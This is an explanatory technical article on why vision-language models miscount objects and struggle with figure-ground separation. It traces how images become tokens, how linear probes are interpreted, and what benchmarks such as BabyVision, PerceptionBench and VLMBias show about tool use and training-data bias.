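# Why vision-language models fail at counting and figure-ground separation

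## How a vision-language model turns a picture into an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and operate software from screenshots. Current examples include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 4 and Alibaba's Qwen models. Their answers are fluent but can be wrong on tasks that look easy, such as counting the objects in a picture or finding a shape inside a pattern. In its developer guide, OpenAI warns that its models may give approximate counts of objects. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude in its *Vision* guide, especially for large numbers of small objects.

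Following one picture from pixels to answer makes it easier to see where such errors can start. The example here is an 800-by-800-pixel photograph of a kitchen table with seven spoons on it, and the question is "How many spoons are on the table?"

### From pixels to image tokens

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of VLMs with three parts: a vision encoder, which turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers); a small network that merges those vectors; and a large language model. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026), which studies what gets lost between pixels and answer, traces the same steps in the later Qwen3.8.

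A computer represents the photograph as 1.92 million numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of the 640,000 pixels. The encoder cuts the photograph into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each side is 800 pixels long, so there are 50 rows of 50 patches, or 2,500 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which one learned linear map turns into a vector. At this point, each vector carries information only about its own patch.

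The patches' vectors then pass through the encoder's attention layers. Each layer compares the vectors with one another and adds to each a weighted mixture of the others, with the largest weights on the best matches. After several layers, the vector for a patch on a spoon's handle can also carry information about the spoon's bowl, several patches away. If the encoder represents the handle and the bowl as one object, it forms that representation in these layers.

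The merger then joins the vectors of each two-by-two block of patches end to end and compresses them into a single vector, an image token. One image token therefore stands for a region of 32 by 32 pixels. Along each side of the photograph there are 800 / 32 = 25 such regions, so the language model receives 25 × 25 = 625 image tokens. The formula that *VTCBench* (2025) gives for Qwen3-VL leads to the same number:

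$$\frac{\text{height} \times \text{width}}{16 \times 16 \times 4} = \frac{800 \times 800}{1024} = 625$$

In Qwen3.8, each image token has 2,048 numbers to represent an image region with 3,072 colour values. *ResVision* measured a large loss of fine detail by the end of the encoder, even though tokens of this size seem to have plenty of room for it.

The token grid is fixed before the model recognises any objects, and its lines fall every 32 pixels regardless of what is in the picture. A spoon can fit inside one row of tokens or straddle two. If two teaspoon handles, each ten pixels wide, lie side by side within one row, every token along that stretch represents both handles.

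Qwen3-VL also uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes vectors from three intermediate depths of the encoder, merges them in the same way, and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. This supplies simpler visual features that later encoder layers may have discarded. The original DeepStack added tokens from enlarged crops, but Qwen's version keeps the same grid and the same number of tokens, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026).

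Other models divide the same photograph differently. Claude uses squares 28 pixels wide and counts partial squares at the edges as whole ones. Gemini allots each image about 1,120 tokens by default, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest, according to Google's *Media resolution*. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches and averages these into a 16 by 16 grid of tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

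| Model | What sets the number of tokens | Tokens for the spoon photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8 | one per 32-pixel square | 25 × 25 = 625 |
| GPT-6 Astra | one per 32-pixel square, at default detail | 25 × 25 = 625 (before a billing multiplier) |
| Claude | one per 28-pixel square | 29 × 29 = 841 |
| Gemini 4 | an allowance per image | about 1,120 by default |
| Gemma 3 | a fixed 16 by 16 grid | 256 |

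(OpenAI and Anthropic both use the word "patch" for the larger square behind one token.)

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) explains that the number of tokens in the Qwen models rises in small steps with the size of the image, so a larger copy of the same photograph gets more tokens. Most models also have an upper limit. Recent Claude models, for example, shrink an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449 before dividing it, so each token covers a square about 42 pixels on a side in the original.

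### From image tokens to a number

The 625 image tokens and the tokens of the question form one sequence. In this sequence, a token directly below another in the image is just 25 places later, so the model needs position codes to represent rows and columns. Qwen3-VL gives every image token coordinates for time (used in video), height and width, and rotates parts of the token's vector by angles that depend on these coordinates. When an attention layer compares two tokens, the result reflects how many rows and columns apart they are. Each token has only one set of coordinates, so two teaspoon handles inside the same 32-pixel square share the same coordinates.

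The language model processes the whole sequence through attention layers, where the words of the question can take in information from the image tokens. At the last position, it computes a score for every word or symbol in its vocabulary. It then selects the next piece of text, either by taking the highest-scoring entry or by drawing one at random, with higher-scoring entries more likely to be drawn.

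Nothing in this design forces a VLM to count objects one by one. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026), a survey of counting methods, compares VLMs with older counting systems. One older kind estimates the density of objects at each point of the image and adds up the densities. Another draws a box or mask around each object and counts the boxes or masks. Both get their number by summing over locations in the image. A VLM instead generates its number as a word in a sentence, and the survey notes that it can produce the correct number without having detected the individual objects.

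A VLM can also count in several steps. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL on three forms of counting: stating the number directly, giving a box for each object, and giving a point for each object. With boxes or points, the model writes each object's location into the text one at a time and can refer back to it in later steps.

### Counting, backgrounds and hidden things

Counting here means stating exactly how many objects of a given kind a picture shows. The kind has to be clear, because the same street scene can have different correct counts for vehicles, parked cars and moving cars.

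People can tell how many items are in a small set at a glance, an ability psychologists call subitizing, but they count larger sets item by item. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, adults aged 21 to 60 took about 52 milliseconds longer to respond for each additional dot up to roughly three, and about 359 milliseconds longer for each dot after that. Researchers disagree about where the limit of subitizing lies; *Subitizing object parts reveals a second stage of individuation* puts it at three or four objects for most people, with large individual differences. People can also estimate the size of a large set without counting it.

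Item-by-item counting is a learned procedure. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, use the five principles by which the psychologists Gelman and Gallistel described it in 1978:

- Each item gets exactly one number word.
- The number words always come in the same order.
- The last word gives the size of the set.
- Anything at all can be counted.
- The order in which one visits the items makes no difference.

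Children who know the counting routine still lose their place in large or untidy arrays, skipping items or counting them twice. They do better when they point at each item. Jia and colleagues separate models' errors into omissions, duplicates and "phantoms", which are marks where there is no object. Scoring only the total can miss these errors, because a model that skips one of seven spoons and counts another twice still answers seven.

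People have to find objects before they can count them. Figure-ground separation means deciding which parts of an image belong to an object and which to its background, as when someone picks out a white cup on a white tablecloth. In human vision, the border between two regions usually gives shape to only one of them, which Peterson and Kimchi (2013) call the figure in *Perceptual Organization in Vision*. The other region, the ground, has no shape of its own at that border. *Gestalt Perception*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the ground as seeming to continue behind the figure.

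Several regularities guide the choice. A surrounded region tends to look like a figure, and the psychologist Edgar Rubin included this in his list of principles, which *Directional organization and shape formation* summarises. Closure groups contours into a whole, and *Perceptual Grouping of Closed Contours Is Disrupted* notes that even fragments of a closed outline can look closed. Good continuation is the expectation that a contour runs on smoothly, so two pieces in line with each other look like one edge. These rules also affect what counts as one thing. For example, small squares in a regular square array look like many squares and one large square at the same time.

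Occlusion occurs when one object blocks the view of another. In *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception*, Nanay (2018) uses the example of a cat behind a picket fence. The eye receives strips of cat, but people perceive a whole cat. Inferring the hidden part is called amodal completion. The image alone never determines the hidden shape, because infinitely many shapes would fit the visible parts. People still complete objects within a split second, and they do so constantly, because natural scenes contain many more partly hidden objects than fully visible ones (*Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*). Counting sometimes also requires inferring an object that is completely hidden, such as a tin in the middle of a tightly packed box.

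An embedded figure is a shape whose lines or areas are also part of a larger pattern that hides it. In a children's puzzle, for example, the outline of a comb may double as the twigs of a tree. In 1950, Herman Witkin used such figures in a psychological test in which people had to find a simple line drawing within a more complex one. Grouping helps with the cup and the cat, but it makes an embedded figure harder to find. Where the comb's outline runs smoothly into a twig, good continuation leads the viewer to see the line as part of the tree. de-Wit, Huygelier and colleagues (2017), in *Developing the Leuven Embedded Figures Test (L-EFT)*, built a new version of the test to study how perceptual grouping affects how strongly a shape is embedded.

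### Where a count can go wrong

Suppose the model answers "six" to the question about the spoons. The error can have come from any of five places.

1. The detail never entered the image tokens. One teaspoon at the far end of the table is a few pixels wide, and the tokens for that area are almost the same as they would be without it.
2. The vectors do not tell one object from the next. Two spoons lie nested together, and the model represents them as one spoon-like region. Telling objects apart in this sense is individuation.
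3. The model does not sum the quantity. The vectors distinguish seven spoons in seven places, but nothing later in the network represents a total of seven.
4. The model does not report the number. A total of seven is present in some layer, and "6" still gets the highest score at the output.
5. An expected answer replaces the seen one. The table has six plates and six cups, tables like that nearly always have six spoons, and "six" wins on the strength of the training data.

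This list extends two narrower ones. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) divide counting into individuation, magnitude awareness and symbolic mapping in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. Magnitude awareness is a usable sense of how much there is, which might be enough to compare two sets without naming either number. Symbolic mapping is the step from that quantity to a number word. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* whether the correct count is absent from the model's internal vectors, present but not aligned with the eventual answer, or lost while the model generates text.

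The five faults can occur together, and any of them can lead to the same answer, "six", but they need different fixes. A larger image could preserve the small teaspoon's detail, though it would do little if the model already represents the correct number and fails to output it. Researchers have to examine the vectors inside the model to tell such cases apart.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

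The usual instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher runs many pictures through a model without changing the model, records the vector *h* at some layer for each picture, and trains a simple classifier to predict a property *y* from those vectors:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here *W* and *b* are the numbers that training adjusts, and *g* turns the result into a label such as "seven". The researcher then tests the probe on pictures it was not trained on. If the probe predicts well, a weighted sum can extract the property from that layer.

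The form of the information matters because, in a trivial sense, the pixels already contain the number of spoons, and no later layer can add information about the picture that the pixels lacked. Alain and Bengio observed that deeper layers hold less information than earlier ones, yet linear classifiers work better on them. A probe measures how far the network has got in putting the information into a form that such a classifier can use.

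Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might work out the count itself from vectors in which the model had done no counting. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports this worry from earlier work. If a simple probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no weighted sum recovers, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses.

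Even a simple probe can perform part of a computation that the model may not perform itself. Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect, from one image token at a time, whether a black stone lay at that point of a Go board. They then added up the detections over all tokens and called the sum the hidden number. A correct hidden number shows that the tokens distinguish the stones, which is evidence about individuation. It leaves open whether the model ever forms a total, because the researchers did the adding. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained their count probes on the single vector at the prompt's last text token. Success with these probes is better evidence for a total, because that vector must already combine information from across the picture.

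Neither result shows that the model uses what the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of AI models, explains that a vector can carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. So when a probe recovers "seven" from a model that answers "six", the model may be using a count of seven that gets lost or altered before it reaches the output, or the seven may be a by-product that plays no part in producing the answer.

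To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in a vector, researchers can change the vector and see whether the answer changes. Pang and colleagues masked the vectors of one to five tokens that their probe had marked as stones, and checked whether the model's stated count fell by the same number. El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the vector away from the model's own answer, in the direction their probe associated with the correct count, and compared the effect with pushes in random directions. The masking test is closer to the model's ordinary operation because it only removes information, whereas the pushing test requires researchers to know the correct answer to choose the direction. If pushing improves the answer, it shows that the direction can influence the output, which a probe alone cannot show, but it does not establish that the model relies on that direction without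 the push.

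## BabyVision and the scores of 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. It shows how often models go wrong and on which kinds of pictures, but it cannot distinguish between the five faults.

*Vision language models are blind* (2024), by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, introduced BlindTest, an early benchmark for simple vision with seven tasks built from plain geometric images. For example, a model has to count how often two lines cross, decide whether two circles overlap, or count nested squares. The four leading models of mid-2024 averaged under 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about three-quarters of its answers right. The researchers expected people to score 100%.

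### What BabyVision asks

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, introduced a broader test in January 2026. They had noticed that models which do well on university-level questions still fail at picture puzzles for small children. Starting from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, they defined 22 types of task and picked four or five example images for each. Web searches for similar images gave them about 4,000 candidates. They threw out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. For each remaining picture, an annotator wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution, and two experts had to agree on both the answer and the reasoning. This left 388 questions, in four families:

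- Fine-grained discrimination (eight types) is about small differences between shapes, such as finding the odd one out or matching a figure to its shadow.
- Visual tracking (five types) includes mazes and following one line through a tangle of others.
- Spatial perception (five types) requires working out a three-dimensional structure from a flat picture, for example the number of blocks in a stack.
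- Visual pattern recognition (four types) is about rules such as rotation and mirroring.

About a third of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short answer. A language model, Qwen3-Max, compares each answer with the correct one. Its judgments matched those of human graders in every case the researchers checked.

Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388 questions and got 94.1% right. Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from a single school population, had one 45-minute class period to answer a selection of 20 questions. On this short version, most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro scored consistently above that level, and it was still about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

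The study's best-known result is its comparison of models with children, but that comparison is rough. On a 20-question test, a difference of 20 percentage points is four questions. No child took the full test, so the models' full-test scores cannot be compared directly with those of any age group.

### The first results

On the full test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The best open model, a version of Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, scored 22.2%. Three of the 22 task types are counting tasks, and the models did very differently on them:

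| Task (% correct) | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count clusters | 88.9 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 24.1 |
| Count copies of a pattern | 92.7 | 61.4 | 25.7 | 6.7 |
| Count blocks in a 3D stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5% on the blocks task, the best result among the commercial models. One Qwen3-VL variant scored 21.2%, though its results varied a lot between runs. Some blocks in a stack are hidden, so a model can fail at this task even if it represents every visible block correctly.

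Chen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to what they call a verbalization bottleneck, in which current models translate a picture into something like language before reasoning about it. The translation keeps "a red car on a road" but loses the exact curve of a boundary. They suggest that progress may require new architectures that preserve visual information throughout the reasoning.

BabyVision bases this explanation mostly on a reading of the models' written reasoning. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro described the outlines of four puzzle pieces at some length and then chose the wrong piece. That fits the explanation, but the same thing would also happen if the model's image tokens never carried the exact outline. The researchers also asked three image generators to draw the solutions to 280 adapted questions instead of stating them. If putting the answer into words were the main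 obstacle, one might expect drawing to help a lot. The best generator scored 18.3%, and none of them solved a maze. These results are scored differently, so they can't be compared directly with the written answers, but they don't support the idea that models see the answer and only lack the words.

### Why the scores rose

By the summer of 2026, the best published scores were close to the adult score. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3 itself. However, unlike the models in the January results, these models could write and run Python code while they worked on a question. A model can use code to crop and enlarge part of the picture, or to count the separate patches of one colour.

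Two companies, Moonshot AI and Qwen, have published scores with and without code in their model cards for *Kimi K2.6* and Qwen3.8-27B. These scores make it possible to separate the effect of tools from the effect of training.

| Model | BabyVision without code (%) | BabyVision with code (%) | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 38.4 | Moonshot AI |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 80.2 | Moonshot AI |
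| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6 | 68.3 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8 | 68.5 | Moonshot AI |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | not given | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 | Qwen |

Running code adds between 4 and 31 points to a model's score, and the size of the gain seems to depend on training. The clearest case is Moonshot AI's two Kimi models. According to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, K2.6 has the same architecture and number of parameters as K2.5 and differs only in its training. K2.6 scores 3 points higher than K2.5 without code and 28 points higher with it. Access to Python therefore did little for K2.5, and the retraining seems to have taught K2.6 to use it. The two newest Qwen models show a similar pattern, scoring about the same without code but 15 points apart with it.

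Training also raised scores without any tools. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7%, more than double the 28.9% of Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size. Qwen says the 3.8 series is built on the Qwen3.5 architecture, which suggests that a large improvement doesn't require a new kind of model. Scores for other companies' models had changed less by the spring. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 2 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro when neither used code, and Claude Opus 4.6 was within a point of Opus 4.5.

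Longer reasoning alone explains little of the rise in scores. The low scores in January already came from models running at their highest reasoning setting. Chen and colleagues also compared two versions of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and the one that reasons before answering scored only 2.7 points higher than the one that does not. Newer training may still have made reasoning more useful. Checking this would require scores for Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off.

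It is unclear exactly what changed in training. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) notes that Alibaba has not disclosed the training data of the largest model in the series. One worry is that models trained after January 2026 may have seen the questions, since all 388 are publicly available with reference solutions, according to the *BabyVision* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing tool.

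But memorised answers would not explain why using code adds another 20 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score, since a model that had learned an answer would not need a program to find it. Practice on similar puzzles is a more plausible contributor. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 1,400 new puzzles of the same kind, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but counting hardly improved, rising from 7.6% to 9.1% on blocks, from 2.9% to 5.7% on copies of a pattern, and not at all on clusters. A large company could train a larger model on far more puzzles.

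Public leaderboards often don't say whether a score was achieved with code. LLM Stats' *BabyVision Leaderboard* ranks Kimi K2.6 first with 68.5% and does not mention that this is the score with Python. The scores that another site, BenchLM, listed in November 2026, 82.0% for Qwen3.8-Max and 80.2% for Meta's Muse Spark Open, may also be scores with code. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max in August as a model with built-in vision, but the weights it later released accept only text, and the Qwen card for them has no BabyVision score to check the listing against. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% without code and 85.6% with it, so whether 82.0% is an excellent result or an ordinary one depends on whether Qwen3.8-Max used code.

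### A second test with lower scores

The same models look much weaker on PerceptionBench, which Lin and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 3,000 questions with short open answers, divided among ten abilities such as counting, judging depth, reading text and comparing objects. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's official leaderboard as of 21 September. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best counting score of the 16 models, 62.4%. Claude Fable 5, which leads on BabyVision with code, came sixth with 52.9%.

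| Model | BabyVision with code (%) | PerceptionBench overall (%) | PerceptionBench counting (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 | 57.2 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9 | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2 | 47.2 | 44.2 |

Much of the 25-to-35-point gap between BabyVision and PerceptionBench scores comes from the use of tools. Moonshot AI's card for Kimi K3 gives the same PerceptionBench totals and marks the BabyVision scores, but not these totals, as using Python. When neither test allows code, the gap shrinks and can reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 51.6% on BabyVision and 56.2% on PerceptionBench, while Qwen3.7-Plus scores 64.7% and 51.1%, and Qwen3.8-27B scores 65.7% and 46.6%.

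Tools can also raise scores on PerceptionBench, as Yao and colleagues showed with Qwen3.8-27B. They trained it to crop a region of the picture and view it enlarged, up to three times per question. The training used only screenshots, with no counting questions, and left the vision encoder unchanged. Afterwards the model scored 59.7% overall, level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its counting score rose from 48.5% to 61.8%, so it still got more than a third of the counting questions wrong. When the researchers gave the trained model the same crops without enlarging them, it scored only 52.2% overall, which suggests that many of the original errors were of the first kind, where the detail never entered the image tokens.

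BabyVision also differs from PerceptionBench in that a model can solve some of its puzzles by applying a rule once it has a roughly correct description of the picture. In the January results, GPT-5.2 got 67.9% on logic patterns and 65.0% on rotations, but 8.8% on finding two identical figures. A model can therefore gain many points on BabyVision by getting better at the rule-based puzzles, without improving at the kind of perception that PerceptionBench measures. PerceptionBench is also half a year newer, so developers have had less time to train models on anything like it, which may affect the scores.

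A high total score on BabyVision is weak evidence of counting ability. A score of 90.5% means about 37 wrong answers out of 388, and the percentages Chen and colleagues published for the block-counting task correspond to 22 questions. In principle, a model could get all 22 wrong and still score above 90%, though that is unlikely given how useful code is elsewhere. Narrower benchmarks, such as GestaltBench for hidden figures and MarrBench for the outlines of objects, avoid this problem by testing one ability at a time.

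Moonshot AI's comparison does not include the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The computer-vision company Roboflow (2026) did test GPT-6.2 Astra, and ranked it first among 51 models on 27 November, with 78.0%. Roboflow's tests include reading text and drawing boxes around objects, so this score cannot be compared with scores on either of the other benchmarks. Even the order of the models differs. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* puts Gemini ahead on all five tasks and by 76.8% to 56.0% overall, whereas Kimi K3 leads by 2 points on PerceptionBench.

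## Altered logos and animals: the effect of training data

The fifth fault, in which the expected answer replaces the one shown in the image, is the easiest of the five to provoke. A researcher takes a subject with a well-known number of parts, such as a dog or the Adidas logo, changes that number, and asks a model to count the parts. A model that relies on the usual number will be wrong. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark based on this idea.

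### Pictures in which the familiar number is wrong

VLMBias has 1,392 pictures of seven kinds of subject. To make the animal pictures, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini list well-known animals and Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side. They then had Gemini add a leg in the middle of the body and checked the results by hand, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also used image generators for the logos, such as shoes with a fourth Adidas stripe and cars with a fifth Audi ring. They used code to draw the more abstract pictures, including the patterned grids. In each grid, the number of circles or tally marks per cell rises from the edge to the centre, and one cell breaks the pattern.

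The questions do not name the subject. For animals, the questions are "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Every picture comes in three sizes, with a longer side of 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels.

The five main models in the study, all from the first half of 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They made no mistakes on 66 unaltered pictures. On VLMBias, they averaged 17.05% accuracy and gave the familiar answer 75.70% of the time.

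| Subject | Change | Correct (%) | Familiar answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | one or two extra elements | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 | 88.9 |
| Chess pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Optical illusions | half altered to reverse the answer | 50.9 | 49.1 |
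| Patterned grids | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |

The overall average overstates how well the models counted because it includes the illusions. These are yes-or-no questions, so guessing scores 50%, and half of the illusion pictures are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average falls to 11.4%, and the share of familiar answers rises to 80.1%.

The models' perfect score on unaltered pictures does not show that they can count legs or stripes, because a model that recognises a dog and has learned that dogs have four legs can answer correctly without counting. This is why a model can do well on a standard counting test with ordinary photographs and still fail on altered pictures.

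The models also fail at yes-or-no questions. When Vo and colleagues showed them an altered animal and asked whether it had four legs, or asked the equivalent question about another subject, the models answered correctly only 25.1% of the time. Vo and colleagues also put the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always no, but the models gave it only 11.8% of the time.

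GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, scored 30.7% overall. It did well on chess pieces, with 84.7%, but got only 4.8% on animal legs.

### Prompts, added text and hints

Asking the models to look more carefully made little difference. Telling them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible raised the average by 1.9 points, and asking them afterward to double-check their answer raised it by 2.7. On the animals, telling them to locate each leg before counting added 0.7 points.

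When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%, with the largest drops for o3 and o4-mini. Naming the subject in the question also lowered the scores of the two models they tested this way, by 4.8 points on average. Neither change removed any detail from the altered object, so this is good evidence that a model's associations with a subject influence its count.

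Removing the surroundings had the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 38.1% and cutting the share of familiar answers to 35.1%. The researchers cropped the animals to show mainly their legs, cut the logos out of their scenes, and redrew the other pictures. These changes removed both clutter and cues to the subject, and either removal could have helped.

The researchers also gave two models worked examples: a normal animal and one with an extra leg, each labelled with the correct number. GPT-4.1 improved from 9.5% to 25.3% on the animals, while o4-mini went only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and some of its responses expressed doubt about the labels. The researchers then described the labels as verified and added a hint that the test animal had an unusual number of legs. With the hint, o4-mini gave the familiar number only 13.0% of the time, down from 97.3%, but most of its answers were other wrong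 numbers and only 8.3% were right. GPT-4.1 reached 60.8%, but it may not have counted either. Three-quarters of the altered animals have five legs, so "one more than usual" is a good guess after such a hint.

### Why training favours the familiar number

Vo and colleagues trace the familiar answers to the text language models learn from, which repeats facts such as chickens having two legs. Their tests of open models fit this explanation, because larger models, which can store more facts, gave these wrong answers more often. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and two Pixtral models showed the same pattern.

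Training on images could counteract this habit if it taught models to pay attention to number. An older line of research suggests that it does so only weakly. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. Many VLMs use vision encoders trained in this way or a similar one. In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of *N* pictures with their captions and turns each into a vector. The training rewards it for giving each picture a higher similarity score with its own caption than with the others. Leaving out a scaling factor, the part of the objective that matches pictures to captions is

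$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(i_k\cdot t_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(i_k\cdot t_j)}$$

where *i* stands for the vector of a picture and *t* for the vector of a caption.

Suppose one caption in a training batch is "three dogs on a beach" and the others are about kitchens, cars and wedding dresses. Recognising dogs and a beach is usually enough to pick out the right caption. The number would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "five dogs on a beach", which is rare. Training therefore barely penalises an encoder that ignores the number. Logos give even less reason to count, because practically every Adidas logo in the training pictures has three stripes and the number can be inferred from the brand.

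In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) identified both this problem and a shortage of captions that state exact numbers. They found that caption writers usually switch to phrases such as "a group of" when there are more than six objects. They searched 400 million web images for captions whose number matched an object detector's count, and found more than 158,000 images for "two" but only about 100 for "ten".

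Their remedy was to make the number matter. They assembled about 200,000 pictures with checked counts, and for each caption made a false copy in which only the number was different, such as "eight dogs" for "five dogs". They then added a second objective, in which each picture's own caption competes only with its false copy:

$$L_{\text{count}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(i_k\cdot t_k)}{\exp(i_k\cdot t_k)+\exp(i_k\cdot t_k^{\text{false}})}$$

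If CLIP gives both captions the same score, the loss for that picture is −log(1/2), or about 0.69. The loss can fall below that only if the vectors carry information about the number. The retrained CLIP chose the right number clearly more often on CountBench, a new test with 540 pictures of two to ten objects, and it kept its other abilities. But the method seems to need a lot of data. *CountCLIP* (2024) tried to reproduce it with 2,000 counting pictures and batches of five, and accuracy on CountBench rose from 27.5% to 28.9% at best.

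### How rarely captions count

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortage of counts in newer training data to reporting bias, which means that people describing a picture leave out what their readers don't need. Writing "six cats" instead of "a group of cats" requires counting, and few readers care about the exact number. The researchers link this to the principles of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975, one of which is to give no more information than the situation requires.

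The researchers studied the training data of three open models, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. They searched the texts for the numbers from two to ten, written as words or digits. Many of the hits were not counts, so they checked 100 hits from each dataset by hand to see how many gave the number of objects visible in the picture. They then multiplied the share of texts that contained a number by the share of checked hits that were real counts, which gave a rough estimate of how much of the data teaches counting.

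| Training data | Texts containing a number from 2 to 10 (%) | Texts that count visible objects, estimated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP (LAION-2B) | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Molmo | 28.8 | 16.8 |

For comparison, the single word "black" occurs in 3.2% of OpenCLIP's captions, almost twice the estimate for all nine numbers together. Wrong counts are a further problem. GPT-4 generated much of LLaVA-1.5's training text with instructions to mention object counts, and many of the counts it added were wrong. A model that writes captions can therefore pass its counting errors on to models trained on those captions.

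### More data or different data

Kamath and colleagues tested whether scale closes the gap, using 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pictures. The models had to choose the right number from two to ten for 507 CountBench pictures. Counting improved with more computing power, but so slowly that the researchers extrapolate it would take several orders of magnitude more to reach human accuracy. Among the models they list individually, the best scored 64.1%, while two larger ones scored 59.0% and 60.0%. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help, which suggests that the omission isn't limited to English.

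The extrapolation applies to training on more captions of the same kind, so it does not predict the effect of changing the mixture of training data. Molmo's training data includes far more counting than LLaVA-1.5's, and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Molmo scored 77.5% and 83.8% on the same pictures, compared with 47.3% for LLaVA-1.5 at that size. Molmo and LLaVA-1.5 also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the counting data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher still, at 92.3%, but Anthropic does not publish the model's training data.

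Two smaller experiments tested the effect of the data more directly. In one, Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under general instructions, 23 of the captions included a count, compared with 43 under Molmo's instructions, which ask for objects and their numbers. However, most of the counts were "two", partly because few photographs showed more than two of anything, so better instructions alone would leave larger numbers rare.

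In the other experiment, they briefly trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples. When 39% of the examples involved counting, with equal numbers for each count from two to ten, the model's score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%, so the counting examples account for 3.7 points. The gain and the dataset are both small, and experiments with Go boards show that training on small numbers does not always carry over to larger ones.

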